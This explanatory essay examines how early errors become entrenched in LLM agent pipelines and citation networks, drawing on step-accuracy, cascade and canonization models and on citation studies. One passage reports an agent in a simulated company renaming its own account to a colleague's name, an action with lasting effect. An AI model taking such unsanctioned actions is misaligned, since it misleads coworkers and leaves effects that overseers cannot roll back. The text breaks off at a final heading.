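# How early errors become entrenched in multi-step agent pipelines and citation chains

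## What it means for an error to become entrenched

An error, whether a false claim or a wrong decision, is entrenched when so much later work depends on it that removing it means redoing or losing that work. This is an old problem in science, where papers cite earlier papers to support their claims and a doubtful figure can pass through hundreds of them. It is a newer problem in software built on large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. Such software often does long tasks in steps, and each step takes in text from earlier steps, including any mistakes.

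Biologists have defined entrenchment precisely. *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability* (Wimsatt and Schank, 2004) treats a developing organism as a directed graph, in which points represent parts or events and arrows run from each point to the points it affects. The entrenchment of a point is the amount of the organism that lies downstream of it. Changing a point with a lot downstream is likely to break something. In the paper's simplest models, the chance that a change is beneficial falls exponentially with the number of downstream points. Duplicated parts and modular construction should lower entrenchment, because less of the organism then depends on any one point.

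The same kind of graph describes claims, with an arrow from each claim to whatever rests on it. A *dependent* of a claim is anything that can be reached from it by following the arrows, directly or through intermediates. It can be another claim, a file, a decision or a whole paper.

### How papers rest on papers

When authors need a fact they did not establish themselves, they cite a paper that they hope did. A reader who doubts the fact should be able to follow the citation to data and methods. *Micropublications*, a proposed format for recording biomedical claims, borrows two terms from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin for this arrangement. The backing is the cited document, and the warrant is what the citing authors report it as showing. If the warrant misstates the backing, the claim may lack support, and readers can discover this only by opening the cited document.

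Often the cited document holds no data either, only another citation. A *citation path* is a chain of one or more citations leading from a paper that states a claim to a paper cited for it. If A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A to C through B. Ten papers in a single line have nine citations and 45 paths, and branching makes the number of paths grow much faster. Greenberg's *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009) mapped the literature behind one belief about a muscle disease, inclusion body myositis, and found 242 papers, 675 citations and 220,553 supporting paths. These paths are not independent confirmations of the belief.

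*Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025) traces two figures that appear at the start of many papers on water and farming: irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of the fresh water that people withdraw. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for these figures contain original data. The figures may still be roughly right, since the paper shows that they are poorly supported, not that they are false. It estimates that the water share could be anywhere from 45 to 90%. Computer models can also depend on such figures. CLM4.5, a model of the land surface, uses the 70% figure as an input when it calculates soil moisture. If the figure had to change, somebody would have to rerun the model and then check what other people had concluded from its output.

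### How an agent's steps rest on earlier steps

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". In each turn, the model writes either an answer or a *tool call*, which asks the surrounding software to, for example, search the web, open a file or send a message. The result comes back as text, and the next turn begins. The model's *context* is everything it receives when it produces its next output: the instructions, earlier messages and tool results. A *run* is one complete attempt at a task, including its recorded steps. A *pipeline* is a sequence of steps, by one or more agents, in which later steps take earlier outputs as input.

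Long tasks overflow a model's limited context, and Anthropic describes three ways to handle this. The model can summarise the conversation and continue from the summary. It can keep notes in a file to read later. Or a lead agent can give parts of the job to sub-agents, each of which may work through tens of thousands of tokens (roughly, word fragments) and return a summary of one or two thousand. All three methods can pass on a conclusion without its evidence. Anthropic also recommends clearing old tool results from the context as one of the safest ways to save space, and it usually is safe. But if the model misread a search result, clearing that result removes the text that would expose the mistake, while the misreading stays in the summary.

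An error can also persist when the agent keeps seeing evidence against it. *KEEPER* (2026), a paper on agents' written memory, describes an episode in which the stored note said a metal pot contained an unknown substance, although the agent repeatedly observed that the pot was empty. Successive updates corrected the note's claim about which room the agent was in but kept the false claim about the pot, which eventually became vague and then disappeared without ever being corrected.

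An error can also change form as it passes through several agents. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a financial analysis pipeline with four agents: a researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst computes ratios, a writer turns them into prose, and a reviewer checks the result. In their illustration, the researcher reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when the filing has $63.1 billion. The analyst uses that figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, which the writer attributes to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer, which has no source documents and can check only for internal consistency, approves the result.

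### Accumulation, contagion and entrenchment

People say that errors "compound" in long tasks, and they mean at least three different things by it.

*Accumulation* means that more steps give more chances to err. If each step is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, and nothing corrects a mistake, then a run of *t* steps is free of error with probability *p* to the power *t*. At 99% accuracy per step, a run of 100 steps is free of error about 37% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show that the chance of an error-free run falls to *s* after ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. The chance falls to 50% after about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy allows a much longer task.

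In *contagion*, one error makes the next more likely, so *p* itself falls. Sinha and colleagues tested for this by having models keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a list. They replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. This effect, which they named self-conditioning, did not shrink in larger models, but recent models that reason at length before answering did not show it. Contagion therefore appears to be a trait of particular models, and possibly a temporary one.

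*Entrenchment* is how hard an error is to remove, and it can grow even when every later step is correct. Suppose a model writes down a wrong total at turn 3 of the running sum and then adds perfectly for the next 97 turns, so that all 97 later totals are wrong. Sinha and colleagues deliberately exclude these inherited errors from their measure of step accuracy, which scores each update regardless of the total it started from. The repair here is trivial, because one can subtract the discrepancy from the latest total. Entrenchment becomes a serious problem when no such adjustment exists, as in a report whose calculations, recommendations and choice of people to interview all followed from one bad number.

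Errors may not always become harder to remove with time. Software engineers commonly hold that a defect takes far more effort to fix the longer it stays in a system. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, tested this rule on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no consistent or substantial increase in effort. They also traced nearly every citation for the rule to one 1981 textbook and related works, so the rule had itself spread mostly by citation. All 171 projects used the same development method, which limits how widely the result applies. More importantly here, the study measured delay in project phases, which is only a proxy for how many things depend on an error. A ten-year-old mistake that nothing depends on is easy to remove. Menzies and colleagues suggest better tools for restructuring code as one reason the old rule may no longer hold,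 which fits Wimsatt and Schank's view that entrenchment depends on how a thing is put together.

An early error may disappear before anything depends on it. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) tracks individual claims as they pass from agent to agent, and allows for a false claim to be preserved, softened, corrected, amplified or replaced. Sometimes an error persists even though removing it would not yet affect any later work. In the handoffs that *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examines, a receiving agent may cite the correct evidence in its reasoning and still adopt the previous agent's wrong conclusion. An error that persists in this way can become entrenched as later steps come to depend on it.

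### A small example

Suppose a company asks a research agent about a market it might enter. The agent finds a trade website, source S1, which puts the market at $8 billion a year. The true figure is $5 billion. The agent then writes four claims, drawing on two further sources that are both sound: S3, the annual accounts of the largest firm, which show sales of $2 billion in this market, and S4, a regulator's inquiry which concluded that no firm there can set prices alone. (Each source has the number of the claim it feeds. There is no S2, because C2 needs nothing beyond C1.)

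| Claim | What the agent wrote | What it rests on | With the true market size |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | The market is worth $8 billion a year | S1 | $5 billion |
| C2 | A 10% share would bring in $800 million a year | C1 | $500 million |
| C3 | The largest firm holds 25% of the market | C1 and S3 together | 40% |
| C4 | No single firm controls prices | Either C3 or S4 | Still stands on S4 |

Now suppose somebody notices the mistake and corrects C1 to $5 billion. C2 still gives $800 million and C3 still gives 25%. A search for the wrong figure misses both sentences because neither contains "$8 billion". The corrected C1 doesn't openly contradict C3 either, since the largest firm could hold 25% of a $5 billion market. Only someone who goes back to the accounts in S3 will see that its share isn't 25%. Checking the arithmetic also finds nothing, because the agent did it correctly throughout.

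*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) gives an everyday example. An assistant records in memory that the user is free on Friday afternoon and, based on that, that a 3pm review is feasible. The user then mentions a Friday afternoon flight. The assistant updates the entry about availability but not the one about the review, so it may still schedule the meeting.

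The opposite mistake is to delete every claim downstream of the bad source. That would discard C4, which S4 supports by itself. Wang, Zhao and colleagues ask of each link whether the later claim would survive if the earlier one were gone. Answering that across a whole body of work requires a record of what each claim rests on.

Such a record is called *provenance*, which *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, defines as information about the "entities, activities, and people involved in producing a piece of data or thing". W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart and traces the chart back to a table of regional totals, and from there to a government dataset. Each arrow in such a record points from an item to something it was made from. Undoing an error requires following the arrows in reverse, from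 S1 to everything that used it, and this works only if the record includes the sources of every dependent. If the agent had recorded the accounts as the basis of C3 but left out C1, the search would miss C3.

### Where the two settings differ

Papers are public and permanent, and many people write them over many years. The documents in Puy and colleagues' irrigation study date from 1966 to 2024. Nobody can recall a paper once it is published, and a correction has to reach authors who may have no reason to look at the cited work again. Funding can also come to depend on a claim. Greenberg's study found the same citation distortions in research grants funded by the US National Institutes of Health, where they sometimes helped to justify the request.

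A run is short by comparison and often private. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, collected 1,794 runs of coding agents with a little over 63,000 steps in total, or about 35 per run. If C1 turns out to be false, the owner of the run can discard it and start again with a better source. The effort of restarting therefore limits how entrenched an error within a single run can become, while errors in the literature have no such limit.

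An agent's errors can outlast a run through its memory or its actions in the outside world. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates agents that publish software packages and remember which ones have passed a security check. When someone revokes a signing key, the notice names only the key, and the stored verdicts on packages that relied on it stay the same. An agent that stored separate facts in memory published 62% of the packages and other items that had become invalid because of something upstream. The stored records were true when the agent wrote them and became outdated later, but they cause the same errors in whatever depends on them as records that were false from the start. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated company where an agent's action had a lasting effect. The agent had to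 get information from a colleague, but it renamed its own account to the colleague's name, sent its question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not undo the renaming.

Claims are initially easier to trace in papers than in agent pipelines because papers have reference lists. These lists can be unreliable. In the irrigation study, 30 to 40% of citation paths ended at a document that did not contain the claim. The agents in Singh and Pawar's pipeline pass on text with no record of its sources. A full log of a run contains every message and tool result, which is more than a reference list offers. It shows what information an agent had, but not which parts the agent used.

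### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can easily rerun an agent pipeline but not the history of a literature, so the evidence on the two settings differs in kind. Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions, such as the constant accuracy behind the figure of 69 steps, and they fail when those assumptions are wrong. Citation-network studies trace the support for a claim, but they can't show why an author chose a citation or whether the claim is false. Retractions cover only errors that someone caught, but they come closer to an experiment because a journal withdraws a paper on a known date and researchers can see whether later authors stop relying on it.

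With language models, researchers can plant an error, hold everything else fixed and measure its effects. The planted errors may be unlike natural ones; Singh and Pawar made theirs by shifting dollar amounts by 15 to 40%. Recorded runs contain errors that agents made unprompted, so researchers can use them to estimate how often and how early such errors occur, but they label the runs in hindsight. When Zhao and colleagues mark the step after which a run is unrecoverable, they mean that they saw no recovery, and they say that recovery may have been possible. Replaying the run from that step with one thing changed would be a stronger test. Trials of systems that record dependence or roll work back bear most directly on whether anyone can undo an entrenched error, but designers often run them on their own test cases. Wang, Zhao and colleagues, for instance, wrote all 50 cases in their benchmark.

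## What formal models predict about early errors

Researchers in several unrelated fields have modelled how early mistakes affect what comes later. Their models give different predictions about how long an early error should last and what would remove it. All are simple enough to work through with numbers.

### Constant accuracy over many steps

In the simplest model of accumulating errors, an agent with accuracy *p* per step has probability *s* of completing *H* = ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps without error. When *p* is close to 1, the number of steps it has a 50% chance of completing without error is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles that number. Requiring more reliability makes the run much shorter: at 99% accuracy per step, an agent can complete about 69 steps with a 50% chance of no errors, but only about 22 with an 80% chance.

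The formula assumes that every step is equally accurate and that nothing corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues adopt both assumptions only for illustration. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Relaxing these assumptions can change the result substantially. For example, if an agent with 99% accuracy immediately repairs nine out of ten of its errors, its effective accuracy is 99.9%, and the 50% length grows from 69 steps to 693. In experiments, accuracy changes over a run, and in recorded runs, agents sometimes recover from errors, so the formula works best as a baseline.

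Under the baseline, where every step is equally risky, first errors still come early more often than late, because a later step can contain the first error only if every earlier step was correct. Among 100-step runs with 99% accuracy per step and at least one error, the first error falls in the first half about 62% of the time. A study that finds most first errors in the first half of failed runs therefore hasn't shown that early steps are harder.

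The *hazard* is the chance of failing at the next moment, given survival so far. A constant hazard produces a half-life, as in radioactive decay. The evaluation group METR measures the task length, in human working time, at which an agent's success rate drops to 50%. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that a constant hazard explains METR's results, which would make this length the agent's half-life. The agent should then succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long. Later analysts fitted curves in which the hazard falls as a task goes on, and in 2026 Ord concluded that agents probably don't have a constant hazard.

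Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that those curves can't settle the question, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has 90% accuracy per step on half of its tasks and 99% on the other half. Its average error rate at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, the runs still free of error are mostly runs of the easy tasks, so their average error rate at step 21 is about 2.2%, even though no task has become easier. A falling curve is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls, stays level or rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task help distinguish these cases only if the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. This condition did not hold for the two models that Zhao tested.

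### Informational cascades

The step-accuracy model leaves out any effect of one decision on the next. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide in turn and see what earlier people decided, but not why. Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model the same year.

Suppose people are deciding whether to accept a claim that is equally likely to be true or false. Each person has one private piece of evidence, which points the right way 70% of the time. They choose whichever possibility looks more probable, and toss a coin if the two look equally probable.

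Suppose the claim is false. The first person has only private evidence and wrongly accepts the claim 30% of the time. The second person can infer the first person's evidence from that decision. They follow it if their own evidence agrees; otherwise the two pieces cancel out and a coin flip decides. So if the first person accepts, the second also accepts 65% of the time. In 30% of cases their own evidence is misleading, and in another 35% it is correct but the coin flip comes up for accepting. Both people accept the false claim in 19.5% of cases.

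The third person sees two acceptances. This happens 59.5% of the time when a claim is true and 19.5% of the time when it is false, so it favours the claim by about 3 to 1. Contrary private evidence counts against the claim by only 7 to 3, which still leaves it looking 57% likely to be true. The third person therefore accepts it whatever their private evidence shows. The fourth person learns nothing from that acceptance and faces the same choice, as does everyone afterwards. This is an *informational cascade*, and it forms even though everyone reasons correctly.

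The first two people both reject the false claim 59.5% of the time, which starts a correct cascade. In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree, and the third person starts afresh. The probability of ending in the wrong cascade is therefore 0.195/(0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%. That is slightly better than the 30% error rate of a person who ignores everyone else, but the group could do much better by sharing its evidence. A majority vote over eleven people's private evidence would be wrong about 8% of the time, and more people would lower that further, while the cascade's error rate stays at about 25% however many people join.

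A wrong cascade never ends by itself, but weak public evidence can end it, because the acceptances of a thousand people carry no more information than those of the two who started it. In this example, a public finding against the claim needs to be right only 57% of the time to make the next person consider private evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that a public signal can break a long cascade even if it is weaker than any one person's private signal. They also calculate how often a sequence of 1,000 people ends up in the correct cascade when private evidence is right 75% of the time. The figure is 81% without public signals, 86% with an average of one, and 98% with an average of ten.

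They mention a possible real case, a village in New Mexico where 84 farmers grew corn. The share growing a new hybrid rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947 because it yielded three times as much. Two years later the share had fallen to 3% because the villagers had decided the hybrid tasted worse.

Cascades can also reverse if people see each other's evidence and not just each other's decisions, because contrary evidence then accumulates until it outweighs the early signals. When a sub-agent returns only its conclusion, later agents can't see this evidence. The order of decisions matters too, because everyone else copies the first person if that person's evidence is even slightly better than theirs. A better-informed person late in the sequence can break a cascade, which is a reason to put the strongest checker last. But the checker needs evidence of its own, and the reviewer in Singh and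 Pawar's financial pipeline had none.

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the cascade model on people. Participants saw private draws from one of two urns, announced in turn which urn they thought it was, and earned money if they were right. When early predictions made it rational to copy, cascades usually formed. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment, extended it to groups with an incentive to conform, and again saw substantial cascades. Anderson and Holt's sequences were short, so their experiment is better evidence that cascades start than that they last. The cascade model also doesn't transfer directly to language models, because it assumes independent evidence. Two copies of one language model may well make the same mistake, and their agreement would then be weaker evidence than 3 to 1.

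### How false claims become accepted facts

In a cascade, new evidence stops reaching other people. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models a community that keeps publishing evidence, but selectively. In the paper, *canonization* means that a community comes to treat a claim as settled fact.

In the model, researchers repeatedly test a single claim. A test wrongly supports a false claim with probability α and wrongly contradicts a true one with probability β. Every positive result is published, but only a fraction ρ of negative results are. Readers know α and β and update their belief by Bayes' rule after each publication, but they don't account for the unpublished negative results. Testing continues until belief rises above an upper threshold, where the community accepts the claim as fact, or falls below a lower one, where the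 community discards it.

The calculation is easiest in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the claim is true and the probability that it is false. Each published positive result adds ln((1 − β)/α), and each negative one subtracts ln((1 − α)/β). With α at 5% and β at 40%, a positive result adds 2.48 and a negative one subtracts 0.87. Positive results count almost three times as much because readers expect false alarms to be rare and missed effects to be common. Starting from even odds, three positive results in a row raise a reader's belief in the claim above 99.9%.

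A thousand tests of a false claim will produce about 50 positive results and 950 negative ones. If journals print them all, the average publication lowers the log odds by 0.70, and the community soon discards the claim. If only a tenth of the negative results appear, readers see 50 positive results and 95 negative ones, and the average publication *raises* the log odds by 0.29. More research then makes the community more confident of something false. The two effects balance when

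ρ = α ln((1 − β)/α) / ((1 − α) ln((1 − α)/β)),

which is about 15% for these error rates. This fits the main result of Nissen and colleagues. With these error rates and a 99.9% threshold, a false claim will probably become accepted fact unless negative results are at least 20% as likely as positive ones to appear in print.

Requiring more evidence may not help. A higher threshold makes the outcome depend less on luck and more on the average direction of the published results, which favors accepting a false claim if too few negative results are published. When α is 25%, β is 20%, and fewer than about 30% of negative results are published, stricter thresholds increase the share of false claims that become accepted.

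Some real publication rates are low enough for this to matter. Nissen and colleagues cite a review of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, in which 37 of 38 positive studies were published as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative studies were published as negative. Authors had recast another five negative studies as positive. Researchers who try several analyses and report only the one that worked add to the problem by raising α above the level readers assume. If α is 25% but readers believe it is 5%, some false claims become accepted even when journals publish every result.

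Early results matter less here than in a cascade, at least under strict thresholds, where Nissen and colleagues find that the community's initial belief makes little difference. Under lax thresholds, early results can matter a great deal. If testing stops at 90% belief, a single positive result ends it by raising belief in the claim from 50% to 92%.

The model probably overstates the danger for some claims. A negative result about something everyone believes is surprising, so it may be easier to publish. When the model includes this, far fewer false claims become accepted. In evolutionary ecology, for example, early papers on the hypothesis that symmetrical animals are more attractive to mates reported only strong associations, and negative findings became more common as the hypothesis became established. The model is also limited to small facts that rest on one or two dozen studies, so it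 doesn't cover claims such as the link between smoking and cancer.

In the model, testing stops permanently once a claim is accepted. Nissen and colleagues expect that in reality a false fact will conflict with other facts until the field has to re-examine it. Having many claims depend on an error may therefore help to expose it, even as it makes the error harder to remove. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* makes a related distinction between publication and acceptance. An invalid finding does little harm if everyone ignores it, but a field that accepts it can devote years of work and large amounts of grant money to building on it.

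### Two meanings of entrenchment

Unlike cascades and canonization, which concern what people believe, generative entrenchment concerns what they have built on a belief. If each claim feeds two later claims, someone who corrects the original after one generation has two dependent claims to check. After five generations there are 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62, and after ten there are 2,046.

Suppose each dependent has a 99% chance of surviving a change to the original, independently of the rest. The chance that all 62 survive is then 54%. If each has a 95% chance, the chance that all survive falls to 4%. This is the step-accuracy formula with dependents in place of steps, but the number of dependents doubles with every generation.

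Wimsatt and Schank modified a simulation by the biologist Stuart Kauffman. Kauffman had subjected networks of genes to random mutation, with the same penalty for losing any useful connection, and about 45% of the useful connections disappeared over 1,000 generations. Wimsatt and Schank made the penalty larger for connections with more genes downstream. Their networks also lost about half of the useful connections, but almost all of the lost connections had few genes downstream. By analogy, constant revision of a literature might mostly change claims that little else depends on and leave the most heavily used claims in place. The analogy is imperfect, since selection in the simulation preserves useful connections, while a false claim can survive merely because replacing it would take a lot of work.

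Early elements are not always the most entrenched. The simplest models of this kind predict that related animals should differ least in their earliest stages of development, but amphibians, among others, vary a good deal in those stages. Wimsatt and Schank suspect that several early routes can lead to much the same later stage. Similarly, an early claim can be replaceable if a second source supports what rests on it. Wimsatt (2006), in *Generative entrenchment and an evolutionary developmental biology for culture*, extends the idea to culture, where people learn skills in sequence and later skills depend on earlier ones.

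Logicians use "entrenchment" in a different sense. Gärdenfors, in *Belief Revision*, imagines a database with four entries: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, it comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. Together they imply that the bird is white. If it turns out to be black, at least one entry must be removed, but logic does not determine which. A belief's *epistemic entrenchment* is its place in a ranking of how reluctant one is to give it up, and revision removes the lowest-ranked beliefs first.

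The two kinds of entrenchment can rank a premise and its conclusion in opposite orders. In the biological sense, a premise is more entrenched than the conclusions that depend on it. In the ranking that Gärdenfors developed with David Makinson, a conclusion never ranks below a premise that implies it, because anyone who gives up the conclusion must also give up the premise, but can give up the premise alone. For example, someone can stop believing that all European swans are white and still believe that those outside Sweden are.

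In the earlier example, several claims depend on the claim that a market is worth $8 billion, so it is generatively entrenched. But only a trade website supports it, so it should be among the first claims dropped when better evidence arrives. An agent or research field that treats the disruption of giving up a claim as a reason to believe it is confusing how much depends on the claim with how well it is supported.

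Gärdenfors also describes a disagreement about whether people should keep track of the reasons for their beliefs. In a *foundations theory*, they do, and they give up any belief that loses its justification. In a *coherence theory*, they ignore where beliefs came from and make the smallest changes that restore consistency. In the market example, suppose an agent has kept the largest firm's 25% share but not the sales figure behind it. Under a coherence theory it has no reason to reconsider the 25%, whereas under a foundations theory it must drop the 25% because that figure was based on the $8 billion. Foundations theories require more record-keeping, but the computer scientist Jon Doyle argued that keeping such records is also the most direct way to implement coherence theories on a computer.

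### Where the models disagree

The models differ on how much the timing of an error matters. In the step-accuracy model it makes no difference, because an error at any step ruins the run. In a cascade, the first two people can determine what everyone after them chooses. In the canonization model, early results matter mainly when the community is easily convinced. Under generative entrenchment, early errors are worse only to the extent that more work comes to depend on them.

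The models also differ on whether an error becomes harder to remove as more people adopt it. Once a cascade has started, more people joining doesn't strengthen it, but each additional dependent of a claim is one more thing to check and perhaps redo. Bikhchandani and colleagues similarly contrast cascades with conformity that people maintain through punishment or because they benefit from a shared standard. That kind of conformity does become more robust as more people join.

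The prediction that applies depends on whether later authors copied a claim or built on it. Changing a sentence would correct many of the papers that repeat the 70% irrigation figure, but correcting the results of the land-surface model CLM4.5 would require running it again. The cascade model predicts that people would quickly stop believing the old figure if a convincing public correction appeared. Even then, they might well leave CLM4.5's output uncorrected.

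Continued use of a false claim after a correction could therefore mean either that replacing the claim takes too much work or that authors never heard of the correction. The cascade model rules out the second explanation by assuming that everyone sees public information as soon as it appears.

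## How unsupported claims gain authority through citation

Published evidence against a claim reaches only the readers who find it, many of them by following citations. Researchers can check where those citations lead by collecting every paper that states the claim, recording what each one cites in support of it, and drawing the papers as points and the citations as arrows. Ordinary citation databases list which papers cite which but not what for, so someone has to read the sentences in which the citations appear.

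### A belief about a muscle disease

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Greenberg examined citations related to the belief that β amyloid, a protein known for damaging the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and injures the muscle fibres of people with inclusion body myositis. At least 200 articles had stated this as likely or as fact. Greenberg searched a database of medical papers, checked 766 candidates, and kept the 242 that made statements about β amyloid or the molecules the body makes it from. Of the 675 citations attached to those statements, 636 supported the belief, 18 were neutral and 21 were critical.

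Greenberg then compared ten papers that reported relevant experiments. The four that supported the belief all came from one laboratory, did not report how many fibres were affected, and used chemical markers that could not reliably distinguish β amyloid from its precursor. The other six weakened or contradicted the belief. In three of them, independent laboratories examined tissue samples from a total of 35 patients. Such samples typically contain thousands of fibres, but the laboratories found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the rest. In two more, the laboratory behind the supportive papers reported that two of the molecules also appeared in regenerating muscle in every other disease it had tested.

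These ten papers received 214 citations, of which 94% went to the four supportive papers and 6% to the six critical ones. Greenberg calls this *citation bias*, the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. The neglect depended on the result, regardless of who had obtained it. The laboratory that wrote the supportive papers never cited one of its own critical papers, although it cited other experimental papers on β amyloid 104 times. Nobody published a rebuttal of the critical results.

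Other researchers had meanwhile begun to build on the belief. Seventeen papers presented animals or cell cultures as models of the disease on the grounds that patients' muscle overproduces the precursor protein. Of their 32 citations to the ten experimental papers, 31 went to the four that supported the belief. If the overproduction is not specific to this disease, the models do not represent it, and researchers would have to reconsider any conclusions drawn from them.

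A paper can cite critical evidence and still misrepresent it. One of the six critical papers had found neither β amyloid nor its precursor in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the belief. Citing a paper while changing what its content implies is called *citation diversion*. Over the next ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

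Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold and supportive citation paths grew 777-fold, while the critical view had 28 paths by the end of the period. Much of the growth was *amplification*, in which citing papers that contain no data on a claim increases its apparent support. One review article lay on 63% of all paths, compared with about 2% for a randomly chosen paper, and four reviews by one research group lay on 95%.

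Reviews have this effect because each paper that cites a review gains a path to every paper the review cites. Suppose 40 papers each cite one experiment directly, which makes 40 paths. If they all cite a review instead, and the review cites five experiments, there are 45 citations but 245 paths: 40 that end at the review, 5 that start there, and 200 that run through it, although nobody has done another experiment. Path counts are useful for finding the papers on which a literature's argument depends, but they are a poor measure of how many people believe something. The 220,553 supportive paths sound more alarming than the 636 citations that produced them.

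Citation can also make a claim sound more certain. One early paper hypothesized that β amyloid accumulates before other damage appears in the muscle, writing that the deposits "may represent early changes". A later paper stated as fact that the deposits come first, and cited the early paper as its source. This is *transmutation*, in which citation alone turns a hypothesis or hedged figure into a stated fact. Greenberg found 37 citations for the claim about timing, and nine of them were *dead-end citations*, which lead to a paper that does not contain the claim.

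Greenberg measured authority with Jon Kleinberg's method for ranking web pages. A paper is a strong authority if good hubs cite it, and a good hub if it cites strong authorities. Every paper starts with the same score, and both scores are updated repeatedly until they settle. All ten of the top authorities favoured the belief, and six of them had no data on whether it was true. Greenberg then ran a simulation in which every supportive statement also acknowledged equivalent critical results available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers became authorities.

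The score depends only on citations and the simulation added citations, so that outcome is less surprising than it looks. Still, it suggests that the critical papers had not simply appeared too late to compete for citations. Greenberg also concludes that belief in the claim would have been balanced without the bias, but this assumes that authors would have believed what they cited.

Greenberg also did nearly all the classifying. A second investigator checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers, including all those with experimental data. The split of 94% to 6% depends on ten papers, so this check makes it fairly secure. The finer judgements are less secure. Greenberg concedes that people might disagree about whether a few affected fibres in two patients confirm the belief, and anyone who thinks they do would not regard the 7,848 paths as a distortion.

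Greenberg looked for the same distortions in grant proposals, requesting 27 that the National Institutes of Health had funded and receiving nine, which seemed to be the most relevant. Eight of these contained citation bias or some form of invented fact. One proposal justified its focus on β amyloid by saying that it accumulates early in the disease, but the two papers it cited had presented this only as a hypothesis or a likelihood.

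Greenberg suggests that the belief may be an informational cascade. In the cascade model, even weak public evidence can overturn a false consensus, but here the contrary evidence was public for more than a decade and changed little. No review article mentioned it, so many authors may not have known about it. But ignorance cannot explain the behaviour of the laboratory that produced some of it. Greenberg offers a more mundane reason that might apply there, which is that researchers can write paper after paper about a positive result but have little more to say about something an experiment failed to find.

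### Two numbers about irrigation

Puy and colleagues used the same method on a much larger scale to trace the irrigation figures of 40% for crops and 70% for fresh water. They searched the full text of publications for the numbers near words such as "irrigation" and "global", then followed the citations to further documents. They collected 3,693 documents, 768 for the crop figure and 2,925 for the water figure.

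Puy and colleagues found original data in only about 1.5% of the cited documents. They also report that about 80% of citation paths for the food figure and 60% for the water figure end without data, either at a dead end or at a document that gives the number with no source. However, their formula counts documents rather than paths. It divides the number of documents from which some citation chain leads to such an endpoint by the total number of documents. A document that cites both a dead end and a real dataset therefore counts as unsupported, and one that leads to both kinds of empty endpoint counts twice. The true share of paths that end without data could be higher or lower than the reported figures.

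The oldest source they found for the food figure is a Russian book by M. I. L'vovich, translated in 1979, which estimated that 40% of the world's grain in the year 2000 would have to come from irrigated land. Later documents present this forecast about grain as a fact about all crops, and only one document in the network cites the book. The most cited source for both figures is Aquastat, a database run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Its grain data cover 47 countries, about a quarter of the world's countries, and none are in Europe or the Americas. Its compilers have carried most of the values forward from 1995 without updating them.

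Some claims lost or gained hedges as they were cited. One document stated that irrigated farming accounts for 40% of food production and cited a source that gave 40 to 45%. Claims hardened like this in 9% of citation paths in both networks, while in about 8% a flat figure gained a hedge. This near balance suggests carelessness more than a push towards certainty, which should have made hardening much more common than softening. Careless changes can still matter, as when some documents applied the 70% figure for water *withdrawn*, part of which flows back into rivers, to water *consumed*, which does not flow back.

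To check whether the numbers are right, Puy and colleagues recalculated both many times, drawing inputs at random from the ranges found in existing models and datasets. For water, 95% of the results fell between 70 and 85%, with extremes of 45 and 90%. The familiar 70% is therefore at the low end of the plausible range, and irrigation may well take more.

The food figure did worse. The share of grain grown on irrigated land is

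*y*ᵢ*a*ᵢ / (*y*ᵢ*a*ᵢ + *y*ᵣ*a*ᵣ),

where *y* is the yield per hectare, *a* is the area, and the subscripts stand for irrigated and rainfed land. Suppose there are 350 million irrigated hectares producing 4.5 tonnes of wheat each, and rainfed land produces 3.5 tonnes per hectare. Published estimates of the rainfed area run from 700 million to 1,600 million hectares. The lower figure gives a share of 39% and the higher one gives 22%. In the full calculation the results for wheat and maize ranged from 18 to 50%, and four out of five were below 40%. The two numbers spread in much the same way, yet one is probably too high and the other is, if anything, too low. Poor citation is a good reason to check a number, but it doesn't tell anyone which way the number is wrong.

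### When authors cite a critique as support

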